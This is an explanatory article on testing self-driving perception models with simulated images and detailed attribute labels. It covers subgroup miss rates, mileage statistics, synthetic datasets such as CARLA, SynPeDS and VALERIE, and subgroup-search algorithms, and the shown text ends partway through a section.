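# Testing autonomous-driving perception models on synthetic images with detailed attribute labels, and how far the results hold on real roads

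## Why perception models are tested on simulated images with detailed labels

Self-driving cars depend on perception models, neural networks that identify objects, regions and lanes in data from cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). To find out where such a model fails, developers can run it on synthetic images, which come from a simulator or an image generator. Because a simulator places every pedestrian and sets the height of the sun, it can store such details with each image as attribute labels. The labels might record that a pedestrian is a child in a dark coat, 20 metres away and half behind a van, with the sun five degrees above the horizon. Developers sort the model's errors by these labels to find subgroups, such as children at dusk, on which it does badly. It is harder to find out whether the model also does badly on those subgroups on real streets.

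### What the model does and how developers score it

In the full scene, a car approaches a crossing at dusk. A woman is walking across, a cyclist waits at the kerb, and the child stands half behind the parked van. A model for *object detection* draws a rectangular box around each of them and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A model for *semantic segmentation* instead assigns a class, such as road, pavement, vehicle or pedestrian, to every pixel.

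The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Suppose the visible part of the child covers 1,000 pixels, and the model marks 800 pixels as pedestrian, 700 of them correctly. The overlap is 700, the combined area is 1,000 + 800 − 700 = 1,100, and the IoU is about 0.64. In detection, testers commonly count an object as found if a predicted box reaches a set IoU with it, such as 0.5. The miss rate is the share of objects the model fails to find.

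When the camera model misses an object, the car's other sensors may still detect it. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, combines cameras with lidar, which captures 3D shape, and radar, which measures speed and works through rain and fog. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry has also moved away from using a separate small network for each job, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and Waymo now favours fewer, larger models. This makes it harder to trace a weakness to one component, but a tester can still score what the system detects.

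Scores also need to be read against the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). Developers state which places, roads, weather and times of day the ODD covers in formal documents with legal weight. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with a California regulator, cites a wider ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025 and that includes San Diego and Sacramento, among other areas. If the ODD includes dusk, the model has to handle the child behind the van.

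### What an average leaves out

Test reports usually give a mean score, such as mean IoU over all classes or, for detection, mean average precision. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila argue in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* that such means give a developer too little information to validate a model. Their segmentation model sorts pixels into 23 classes, so if its IoU for pedestrians alone fell by 0.23, the mean would fall by only 0.01.

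The same thing happens within the pedestrian class. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 (2%) are children at dusk, and the model misses 40% of those children and 4% of everyone else. It then misses 80 children and 392 others, for an overall miss rate of 4.7%. If it missed only 4% of the children too, the overall rate would be 4.0%, so a tenfold difference in one group's miss rate changes the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

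The problem gets worse when developers use the overall miss rate to choose between versions. If an update lowers the miss rate for the large group to 3% but raises it for children to 60%, the total is now 294 + 120 = 414 misses, or 4.1%. The new version scores better overall even though it misses more children.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, call a subset of data a systematic weakness if people can describe it in ordinary terms and the model does consistently worse on it than its average. To check whether children at dusk are such a subset, a tester needs labels that identify them and enough examples. If they make up 2% of pedestrians, a test set of 500 pedestrians would contain about ten. If the model misses four of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 12% to 74%. Estimating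 the rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 such children, which means labelling some 18,500 pedestrians.

### Why driving more miles does not settle it

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive the car and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take, and their answer became the standard argument for simulation.

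The simplest calculation assumes a car that never fails during the test. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. To claim that reliability with confidence C, a developer needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) failure-free miles. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

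That is the lower bound. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. To show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, they would need 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, a distance Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They listed virtual testing, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies among the methods that would have to supplement it, but did not expect these to remove the uncertainty. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila add that a developer would have to repeat the test-driving after every major software update.

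Ten years later, part of this is out of date. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate. A company can now drive enough miles to show statistically that its cars have a lower injury rate, but only after putting them on public roads, and the software keeps changing while the miles accumulate.

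Real-road mileage is still too low to measure safety for subgroups. Over all those miles, Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against 93 expected from human drivers. That is very good for the public, but seven crashes are too few to split by age, clothing and light. Collecting the same mileage in a condition that makes up 1% of driving takes a hundred times the total distance. Kalra and Paddock's 3.9 million failure-free miles, enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate overall, would become 390 million for such a condition.

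Waymo's robotaxis show that a system with a good overall record can still do badly in a particular condition. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the cars drove into closed sections of highway at least 13 times in April and May. The US road safety regulator said the system either failed to detect closure signs or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception failure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo made corrections, but three more cars entered a closure south of San Francisco in November, and the California DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The 82% figure doesn't cover freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves them out.

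### What a simulator adds

Some scenes are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a test car at night. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. It says it examines tens of billions of miles in simulation, but that figure covers the whole driving system, not just perception.

Real images are also expensive, and existing datasets contain few examples of the people and conditions that safety testers most want to examine. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) still describes large-scale collection of annotated data as costly and slow. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that existing datasets lean towards good weather and under-represent children and people with disabilities.

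Even where the photographs exist, the labels mostly do not. Large public collections of street images record what the task requires, for instance which pixels belong to a pedestrian. They do not record the pedestrian's age or the colour of her coat, and adding this by hand means looking at every figure and guessing. In a simulator, as Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila put it, the detailed description comes as a "by-product" of making the image. (It does take some engineering: Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila had to extend CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, before it would link each visible pedestrian to its labels.)

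The most distinctive advantage of simulated images is that a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In one experiment, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila placed a single pedestrian 12 metres in front of the car and replaced it in turn with each of CARLA's 26 pedestrian figures, keeping the street, weather and daylight the same. This isn't possible on real streets, where children differ from adults in where they walk, when and with whom, so any comparison between the two also reflects those differences.

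Testers can nearly isolate one attribute, such as lighting, by altering real photographs. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) darkened images of well-lit pedestrians to the light level recorded for real pedestrians in the dark, while preserving most other characteristics. A person detector scored similarly on the darkened and the truly dark images. On some measures, however, the scores were similar only when the method also reproduced the noise of a camera sensor in low light, rather than just dimming the image uniformly.

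A simulator can render the 370 children from the earlier calculation in minutes, but only six of CARLA's 26 figures are children, so the tester would have 370 pictures of the same six children. The narrow confidence interval would apply only to those six figures, and children at a real school vary more.

### Training on synthetic images and testing on them

Much of the literature on synthetic driving images concerns training, and its results are easy to mistake for results about testing. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, separate the two uses. Synthetic data can be an "enabler", extra training material that makes a model more robust, or a "probe", a controlled experiment that exposes how a model fails. They discuss as a third topic the synthetic-to-real gap, which is the loss of performance when a model trained on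 synthetic images is used on real ones.

That loss can be severe. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. After training only on synthetic data, the detector missed roughly 90% of pedestrians and 87% of vehicles in real recordings. This is close to a worst case, since every pedestrian in the training data came from one 3D figure in its default appearance. It is also weak evidence about testing, where a model may be trained on real images and tested on synthetic ones, because the size of the gap in one direction can't be inferred from its size in the other. The gap still matters in testing, in the broader sense of any difference between how a model behaves on synthetic images and on real images of equivalent scenes.

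Whether a simulated test has this gap depends on the images used to train the model. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila trained and tested their model in CARLA, and they point out that the test therefore has no domain gap. If the model does worse on one pedestrian figure than on another, unfamiliar graphics are not the reason. This makes the setup well suited to developing test methods. But the model would not be used in a real car, and the weaknesses found are those of a network trained only on CARLA images.

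Manufacturers care about models trained on real images, and simulated images differ from what these models were trained on. If such a model misses simulated children at dusk, it may have trouble with children at dusk in general, or only with the way the simulator draws them. The score alone is not enough to tell which. A good score may also be misleading, because a rendered child may be easier to detect than a real one.

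### Three inferences from one test result

Suppose a model has a high miss rate for children at dusk in a simulated test. A developer may want to draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model does worse on this subgroup in the simulator, that it does worse because they are children, and that it will also do worse on children at dusk on real roads.

Showing that the model does worse in the simulator only requires counting, given enough examples, correct labels and a sensible comparison group. A simulator can readily supply all three.

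It is harder to tell why a model does poorly on a subgroup. CARLA's child figures are about half as tall as its adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila suspect that most of the apparent effect of age in their results is an effect of size, in which case a short adult would fare just as badly. The cause can also be unrelated to the subgroup itself. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila give the example of a classifier that seems weak on one breed of dog when many of the pictures of that breed came from a different camera. When they later examined performance differences between CARLA's pedestrian figures, the figure itself was the reason in only some cases. The cause matters because the usual remedy for a weak subgroup is more training data of that kind. If the problem is size, extra pictures of children close to the car, where they look large, will not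 help much.

The safety case requires test results that hold on real roads, which they can do even if the developer is wrong about why the model fails. For example, a model that overlooks small figures will miss children both in the simulator and on the street, even if the developer thinks the cause is age rather than size. Establishing the cause in the simulator, even beyond doubt, does not show that the finding holds on real roads.

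The direct way to check whether results on synthetic images hold on real ones is to run the same model on a real image and a synthetic image of the same scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that matching outputs still leave room for doubt. Their example is a steering model that gives the same angle for both images, but relies on lane boundaries and road texture in the real one and on artefacts in the sky in the synthetic one. The outputs may no longer match in a different scene, and real images are hardest to get for the rare and risky scenes that make simulation attractive.

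## How simulated images and their attribute labels are made

In a simulator, a label such as "child" comes from the 3D model of the pedestrian. The simulator fills each street with models from a library, called assets. Someone needs to describe each asset only once. To label an image, the software then identifies which assets are visible in it.

### From a camera ray to a label

CARLA could not do this for pedestrians when Gannamaneni and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, started working with it. For every camera image it produced a matching image that gave the class of each pixel. A tester could see which pixels showed pedestrians, but not which pedestrian they showed, and two people standing close together merged into one patch. The researchers took CARLA's simulated radar, which already traced rays through the scene, and turned it into a sensor that identifies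 people:

1. For each image, the sensor sends out 200,000 rays over roughly the camera's field of view, to a distance of up to 200 metres.
2. Each ray stops at the first solid object it meets. If that object is a pedestrian, the sensor saves the pedestrian's instance number, which CARLA assigns when it places a figure in the street and which is valid only for that run.
3. The instance number leads to the asset, one of the 26 pedestrian figures in CARLA's library.
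4. The asset supplies gender, age, skin colour and clothing colours. The software adds the figure's position and the settings for sun and fog.

One of the resulting records contains these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Instance number | 220 |
| Asset | 0005 |
| Position in the town (x, y) | 190.0, 147.0 |
| Gender, age, skin colour | female, adult, white |
| Shirt, trousers | green, red |
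| Sun angle, sun direction | 30, 250 |
| Fog density | 10 |

The position, sun and fog values are exact because they are simulation settings. The remaining labels are as reliable as the descriptions of the 26 assets, and each asset's labels are fixed. Asset 0005, for example, is always a white woman in a green shirt and red trousers. If few other figures wear red trousers, a low score for red trousers may just be a low score for this figure. To put red trousers on one of the six child figures, a tester would have to make a new asset.

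The rays also miss some people. The camera image has 1,920 × 1,280 pixels, so there is roughly one ray for every dozen pixels. If only a few pixels of someone show past the side of a van, every ray may miss them, and they appear in the image without a record. Gannamaneni and colleagues accepted this for their preliminary experiments because more rays need more computing time. The rays miss the most heavily occluded people, and small figures more often than large ones, so a perception model's miss rate calculated from the records alone would leave out some of the hardest cases, probably including more children than adults.

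The main dataset has 10,099 images, of which 7,394 are for training, 1,303 for tuning and 1,402 for testing. They all show one small CARLA town in the default weather, with 150 pedestrians and 30 vehicles moving around. The researchers chose this town for its narrow roads, which keep pedestrians close to the car and so large in the image. They also made small sets for controlled tests. One has 2,046 images of a single figure at different positions between 10 and 35 metres ahead. Another has 181 images for the experiment that swaps the figures at one spot, and a third repeats those 181 at night.

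### SynPeDS and the KI Absicherung project

The CARLA extension came out of KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), Volkswagen led 24 partners, including BMW, Bosch and Intel, in working out how to use evidence to argue that a car's AI functions are safe.

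The project also produced a much larger dataset, which *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) presents as a tool for systematically analysing the safety of pedestrian detection in cities. Its labels give the class of each pixel, distinguish individual people, and include 2D and 3D boxes. Part of the data also has lidar scans, body poses and labelled body parts. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written with Volkswagen, used 216,785 of the project's images while the dataset was still growing.

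The partners released the images in nine batches, and the labels differ between them. Hagn (2024), one of the dataset's creators, reports in the dissertation *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* that the fourth batch added asset numbers and the fifth added occlusion values, but only for one of the two rendering methods. Only part of SynPeDS can therefore be used to sort a model's errors by occlusion. The number of different human figures also grew, from 13 in the first two batches to 89.

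In one part of SynPeDS, similar to the earlier example of the child behind the van, a pedestrian steps into the road between two parked cars. The scene is modelled on tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The designers varied 13 properties, including the pedestrian's figure, pose and position, the type and colour of the parked cars, and the height of the sun. With five values for each property, a complete grid would need 5¹³ images, about 1.2 billion. They instead chose a set of just over 16,000 in which every combination of values for any three properties appears at least once. This is enough to expose a weakness that depends on, say, one figure, a low sun and a dark car, but it may miss a weakness that needs four particular values at once.

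The figures' movements were recorded from people in motion-capture suits and include lying, crawling and sitting poses that the creators could not find in a comparable set of real pedestrians. Stauner and colleagues do not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias. In *VALERIE22*, Grau and Hagn (2023) mention a bias in the fourth batch, where pedestrians were distributed unevenly. This was discovered because the labels give every figure's exact position.

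The project's simulated images come with values for fog, cloud, wet ground, time of day and lens flare. CityPersons, the set of real German street images that Smajić used for comparison, has no values for these or for occlusion. To estimate occlusion in the real images, Smajić fitted a linear formula to about 3.3 million simulated pedestrians whose true occlusion was known, then applied it to the real pedestrians. On about 830,000 other simulated pedestrians held back for testing, the formula was off by 9.6 percentage points on average. Its error on real pedestrians is unknown because there were no true occlusion values to check it against.

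### VALERIE

Intel contributed a tool chain called VALERIE to the same project, which builds streets automatically. A generator first lays out a road of a given width and lines it with buildings. It then places people, cars and trees at random, at densities the tester sets, and can change the time of day or the camera position before each image. The renderer simulates the physics of light more closely than a game engine does. The last step adds noise, blur and colour fringes to imitate the camera used for Cityscapes, another collection of real German street images.

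Unlike the CARLA extension, VALERIE measures occlusion by counting pixels. Along with the scene, it saves the outline each person would have with nothing in front of them, then compares the number of pixels in that outline with the number visible. One sample record describes a person about 70 metres away who would cover 315 pixels but shows only 6, which gives an occlusion of 1 − 6/315, or 98%. CARLA's rays could easily have missed this person. The record also identifies the object in front and gives the person's contrast with the background.

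Grau and Hagn published the VALERIE22 dataset to help researchers understand what limits a model's performance. Hagn lists eight sequences with 19,266 images in total, but this overstates the variety, because 10,855 of the images belong to one sequence that repeats 700 scenes in different light. The public files identify each figure's asset, but the release omits the database that lists age and gender, which makes subgroup testing harder. Outside researchers can find out which figures a model misses, but they have to look at the images to see which of those figures are children.

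### Virtual KITTI 2 and the size of a box

The datasets described so far show invented streets, but Virtual KITTI 2 recreates selected drives from KITTI, a widely used set of camera and lidar recordings from in and around Karlsruhe. It has about 2,000 frames, according to *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025). Each frame also exists in versions with different weather, light or camera angle, and the labels cover depth, motion, the class of each pixel and boxes around vehicles. Because every virtual frame has a real original, the dataset suits direct comparisons of a model's behaviour on real and simulated images. But it has no labelled pedestrians, so it can't be used to test how models perceive children.

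Its labels follow KITTI's closely, which matters a great deal. A simulator can draw a box around the full extent of a car. A person labelling a lidar scan usually sees points on only one or two sides of the car and has to judge where the rest of it ends, so boxes drawn by people can be tighter. To measure the effect of this difference, Marcus and colleagues kept the same lidar scans simulated in CARLA and changed only the boxes, shrinking them to imitate human labelling. The table gives the average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more cars and raises fewer false alarms.

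| Detector trained on | Tested on | CARLA's own boxes | Shrunken boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | CARLA | 93.2 | 89.5 |
| KITTI | CARLA | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| CARLA | KITTI | 37.3 | 62.8 |

The middle row matters to testers because it covers a model trained on real data and tested in simulation. The labelling rule caused almost 25 points of its apparent failure. The detector's score for 2D boxes in the camera image shows that it was finding the cars, and that score hardly depended on the choice of boxes (84.3 against 86.4). Its 3D boxes were the wrong size by CARLA's standard.

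The researchers shortened each box by 0.2 metres plus a quarter of the difference between the box's length and the length spanned by the lidar points inside it. For example, if a car is 4.5 metres long and its points span 3.3 metres, the difference is 1.2 metres and the box shrinks by 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.5 metres. With the smaller cuts in width and height, the old and new boxes overlap by about 80% even when both are centred on the car. KITTI counts a car as detected only if the overlap is at least 70%, so a modest further error in position turns it into a miss.

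The experiment can't separate the effect of labelling habits from the effect of CARLA's cars being larger than those in Karlsruhe, since smaller boxes compensate for both. Some of CARLA's boxes were also plainly wrong, so even "exact" simulator labels need checking. Marcus and colleagues had to correct the box sizes for certain vehicle models and add boxes for the unlabelled parked cars that are part of CARLA's town maps.

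Simulated and real datasets can also differ in which objects they label. Parallel Domain, a company that sells simulated data, labels tiny and severely occluded objects in its *Open Synthetic Dataset for Improving Cyclist Detection*, and users may have to filter these out to match the rules of a real dataset. Few human labellers would draw a box around the VALERIE pedestrian with six visible pixels, so a model that ignored such a pedestrian would not be penalised on real test data but would be marked as missing one in simulation. If children are behind parked cars more often than adults are, this difference alone could make a model look worse on children.

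### Many faces on one body

Even 89 human figures are few compared with the people on a real street, and modelling new ones by hand is slow. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, published in May 2026, tries a faster method. The researchers trained an image generator, StyleGAN2, on about 24,000 flattened pictures of faces. They then wrapped each generated face around a 3D head and attached the head to one existing body, which kept its skeleton and animations.

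To control age or gender, they first generated 5,000 faces and had a separate model label them. The generator represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, *w*. For each attribute, they found the direction *d* in the space of these lists that best separates faces with the attribute from faces without it. Changing *w* to *w* + α*d* makes the face look, for example, younger, and α sets the size of the change. Too large a change distorts the face, so they limited its size and pulled the result towards the average face.

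The age label of such a figure is the labelling model's estimate and applies only to the face. The method leaves the body unchanged, so it can't vary height, which Gannamaneni and colleagues suspect matters more than age. Distance also weakens the effect. The person in the VALERIE record would be 46 pixels tall without the obstruction, with a head about six pixels high. Variety is also uneven across the age range. The training pictures included 2,991 faces of children under ten but only 35 of people aged 71 to 80.

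The figures were evaluated as training material, not as test cases. A camera-based detector scored 88.0 on KITTI's pedestrians after training on 6,000 KITTI images, and 91.7 after training on those plus 6,000 synthetic images. With 3,000 of each, it scored 45.1. No experiment compared varied faces with the same figure left unchanged, so the gain can't be credited to the faces. It is also unknown whether testing with the new figures would reveal weaknesses that testing with the original one misses.

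### Restyled, reconstructed and generated scenes

Newer methods make more realistic images, usually with less certain labels. The table compares them with an ordinary simulator.

| Source of the image | Exact labels | Labels someone requested or estimated | What a tester can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | position, distance, light settings | none, if the asset descriptions are right | anything in the asset library and settings |
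| Simulator image restyled by a neural network | the simulator's, wherever the network leaves objects intact | the look of a real camera | as in the simulator, plus the visual style |
| Scene reconstructed from a real drive | camera position, objects the tester inserts | age, clothing and other traits of the people recorded | viewpoints near the original route, added or removed objects |
| Image generator with a text prompt | none | everything in the prompt | anything that words can describe |
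| Learned world model | none in the image itself | weather, layout, other road users | the car's movements and the requested conditions |

*Restyling* keeps the simulator and changes only the look of its output. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) presents a tool that makes CARLA images resemble Cityscapes, KITTI or a third real dataset at 13 images per second. The tool's network also receives CARLA's internal data on depth, surfaces and materials, which helps it keep objects in place. The labels carry over from the simulator, so they can become wrong if restyling changes what the image shows. Earlier restyling networks sometimes painted trees into the sky, and those pixels were still labelled "sky". Pasios and Nikolaidis cite such artefacts as one reason training on restyled images had brought little improvement. Smaller changes could do as much damage to a subgroup test, because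 an image ends up in the wrong group if the network lightens a dark coat.

*Reconstruction* begins with a real drive. Software fits a 3D model to the recorded images, adjusting it until its renderings match them. The model is often made of millions of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, a technique known as Gaussian splatting. A tester can then move the camera or insert another car, and the street looks like the real one because the model was built from photographs of it. Picture quality drops as the camera leaves the recorded route, and walking people are harder to reconstruct than buildings because their shape keeps changing. Lighting is also hard to change because the recording includes the original shadows, so turning a midday drive into dusk means estimating how every surface would look with the sun lower. A pedestrian in the recording has no asset description, so someone still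 has to guess her age, as with an ordinary photograph.

*Image generators* work from a written description, whereas a simulator renders an existing scene and takes its labels from that scene. A tester may ask a generator for "a child in a dark coat crossing the road at dusk" and receive a picture of a teenager or of two children. Distance is especially uncertain because the picture has no underlying 3D scene to measure, and some generators, such as DALL-E 3, are poor at putting objects where the user wants them. Testers can give certain generators a map of where each object should go, which makes the positions more reliable but still not exact. With or without a map, a person or another model has to inspect the results. If the inspecting model has trouble recognising children in the dark, it will throw out images of them that the test needs.

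*World models* extend this to video. They are neural networks that learn from recorded driving to predict what the cameras will record next, given the car's movements. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, also accepts the weather, time of day, road layout and 3D positions of other road users as inputs. Waymo introduced a world model in 2026 that generates lidar data along with the camera images. Inputs like GAIA-2's give a tester far more control than a sentence does, but the network may not follow them exactly. If the tester specifies a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the network draws one at 23, the label is wrong by three metres, and the tester can find the error only by measuring the finished video separately.

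## Finding weak subgroups inside simulated data

The simplest way to use attribute labels is to change one attribute, keep the rest of the scene fixed and see how the model's score changes. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021), in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving*, did this in CARLA with the segmentation network DeepLabv3+. They trained it from scratch on their 7,394 training images five times, with different random seeds, to avoid mistaking a quirk of one training run for a weakness of the network. All five models reached a mean IoU of at least 70% over the 23 classes on images held back from training.

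The researchers scored each pedestrian by cropping a rectangle around them in both the true labels and the model's prediction, then calculating the IoU inside it. This works well for someone standing alone. If two people overlap, the rectangle contains parts of both and the score can be wrong, so the tests with one pedestrian are more reliable than averages from crowded streets.

### Moving one figure, then swapping it

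For the position test, the researchers placed asset 15 at points from 6 metres left of the car to 7 metres right of it, and 10 to 35 metres ahead, in five orientations at each point. The models did better when the figure was close to the car and near the middle of the image. Scores were uneven between left and right, dropping from 6 metres to the right, where the figure stood on grass. Pedestrians in the training images were mostly on pavements and crossings, so the models may have learned to expect people there rather than on grass. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and they did not test the same spot with paving instead of grass.

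Hagn found a similar effect in a segmentation model trained on a batch of SynPeDS in which pedestrians stood only on pavements. When a test image showed a person standing in the road, the model recognised the person but labelled the road beneath them as pavement. A tester who sorts errors only by pedestrians' age and clothing would miss this weakness.

Gannamaneni and colleagues then placed each of CARLA's 26 figures in turn at the same spot 12 metres ahead, first in daylight. Most white figures scored lower than brown and tanned ones. The scores for assets 11 and 14 also spread almost twice as widely as those for assets 4, 19 and 24.

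The result on skin colour may reflect other differences between the figures. The experiment compared only 26 figures, each with its own fixed clothes and build, so a white figure may score badly because its coat resembles the wall behind it. To isolate skin colour, a tester would have to recolour one figure's skin and leave everything else unchanged.

The researchers then repeated the test at night, a condition missing from the training images. IoU fell for every figure, but it fell more for asset 15, which had scored well by day, than for assets 4 and 26. For the child figures, IoU was consistently below 5%. The models almost entirely missed children 12 metres away, a distance that a car at 30 km/h covers in about a second and a half. The figures stood under a streetlight, and the researchers suspect that scores would be slightly worse away from it.

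The collapse at night is no surprise for a model trained only on daylight images. It is more useful to know that the drop varied between figures. A tester who ranked the figures by their daytime results would have put asset 15 among the safe ones, but that ranking did not hold at night.

### Age, size and training frequency

The obvious explanation for a weak subgroup is that the model saw too few examples of it. If that were generally true, repairs would be easy. Gannamaneni and colleagues sketch a loop in which a developer finds a weak subgroup, orders more images of that kind from the simulator, retrains the model and tests again. (The failed test images themselves have to stay out of the training set, because the next test would then measure how well the model remembers them.)

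Their own results give this explanation little support, because how often a figure appeared in training did not determine how well it scored. Asset 26 appeared often and scored well, but asset 8 scored about as well despite appearing far less often. Asset 12, a child, appeared about as often as asset 26 and scored worse. Scores did collapse on night scenes, which were absent from training, so a complete gap in the training data clearly mattered. Nobody retrained the models with more images of the weak figures, which would have tested the explanation directly.

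With Asset 12, age and size are again hard to separate. A child half an adult's height with the same proportions covers a quarter as many pixels at the same distance, so a child 12 metres away looks about as big in the image as an adult 24 metres away. The models also did worse on distant adults, so size alone could explain a child's low score.

This is confounding, where two properties vary together, so their effects can't be told apart. Age and height are almost completely confounded in CARLA's library, because every child figure is shorter than every adult figure. Rendering more images from the same spot would not separate the two effects. The tester would have to shrink an adult figure to a child's height, or enlarge a child figure, and rerun the test. If the small adult scored as badly as the child, size would be the cause. Comparing a child at 12 metres with an adult at 24 metres needs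 no new figure, but it also changes where the figure's feet are in the image and what is behind it.

### Searching every combination

Controlled variation covers only the attributes that a tester thinks of varying. A weakness may also appear only when several conditions occur together, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. The SynPeDS scene with the pedestrian between parked cars has 13 properties with five values each. A subgroup can fix each property at one of its values or leave it open, which gives six options per property and 6¹³ − 1 subgroups, or about 13 billion. Even nine yes-or-no attributes give 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 subgroups.

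Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, offer a way to search such a space without checking all of it. Their algorithm works on any table that lists examples, their attributes and the model's error on each. For pedestrian detection, each row would be one pedestrian, with an error of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the subgroups with the highest score, which it calculates as

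score = α(E/e − 1) − (1 − α)(N/n − 1)

where E is the average error in the subgroup, e is the average error over all the data, n is the size of the subgroup and N is the size of the whole dataset. A high error rate raises the score and a small size lowers it. The tester chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the error counts against the size. The full dataset always scores 0, and only subgroups that score above 0 are of interest.

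The earlier example had 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 were children at dusk. The model missed 40% of those children and 4.72% of pedestrians overall, so E/e is about 8.5 and N/n is 50. With α = 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the score is 0.95 × 7.5 − 0.05 × 49, or about 4.7, and the children appear in the results. With α = 0.5, the same data give a score of about −21, and the children are left out. For any α below about 0.87, the penalty for the group's small size makes the score negative, even though the group's miss rate is more than eight times the average.

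The algorithm also ignores subgroups below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. In the example, that is 100 pedestrians. The limit protects against flukes, but it also excludes rare cases unless the tester first renders more of them.

To save time, the search starts with single attributes and adds one condition at a time. Adding a condition can't increase a subgroup's size or its number of misses. The miss rate may still rise, because the condition may remove mostly easy cases. Sagadeeva and Boehm therefore calculate the highest score that any narrower subgroup could reach. The 200 children at dusk account for 80 misses, so children at dusk in dark coats can account for at most 80. A subgroup must contain at least 100 pedestrians to count, so their miss rate can be at most 80% and their score at most 10.2. If the tester wants the ten worst subgroups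 and the search has already found ten that score above 10.2, it can skip every narrower version of "children at dusk" without checking any pedestrians.

This shortcut, called pruning, never discards a subgroup that belongs on the list, so it gives the same result as a complete search. Without pruning or removing duplicates, a search of a small salary table with ten attributes ran out of memory after four conditions. With both, a search of 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo reached six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of 13 computers.

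Pruning works less well when attributes are correlated. On US census data, where many columns overlap, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop their search at subgroups defined by a few conditions. The problem is extreme in CARLA's labels because each figure always wears the same clothes. If a model does badly on asset 5, the woman in the green shirt and red trousers, "red trousers", "women in red trousers" and "red trousers with a green shirt" may all appear on the list of weak subgroups and describe largely the same images.

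*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied SliceLine to pedestrian detection, with each subgroup defined by at most two conditions. In a trial on an artificial table with nine yes-or-no attributes, this limit left 162 subgroups, about 30 of which counted as weak. The limit made pruning unnecessary, but a weakness confined to children in dark coats at dusk would show up only in diluted form, within larger subgroups such as children at dusk or people in dark coats at dusk.

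Any search through thousands of subgroups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider this unlikely because subgroups have to be large and a person inspects a short list at the end, but that seems optimistic. Suppose a model's true miss rate for pedestrians is 4.7% in every subgroup, and a search covers 10,000 subgroups of 100 pedestrians each. Two or three subgroups would be expected to show a miss rate of 14% or more, about three times the average, and these would head the list. SliceFinder, an older algorithm, includes statistical tests against such false alarms. Another remedy, which is easier with a simulator, is to render new images for each subgroup on the list and count the misses again.

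### Comparing similar pedestrians

A search finds subgroups with high error rates, but the attribute that defines a subgroup may not cause its errors. One pedestrian figure may score badly because it appeared far away or behind cars more often than the others. In 2023, Gannamaneni and colleagues proposed a way to check this with data testers already have, and tried it on the CARLA images. Their table listed 24,424 pedestrians, each with an IoU from a DeepLabv3+ model.

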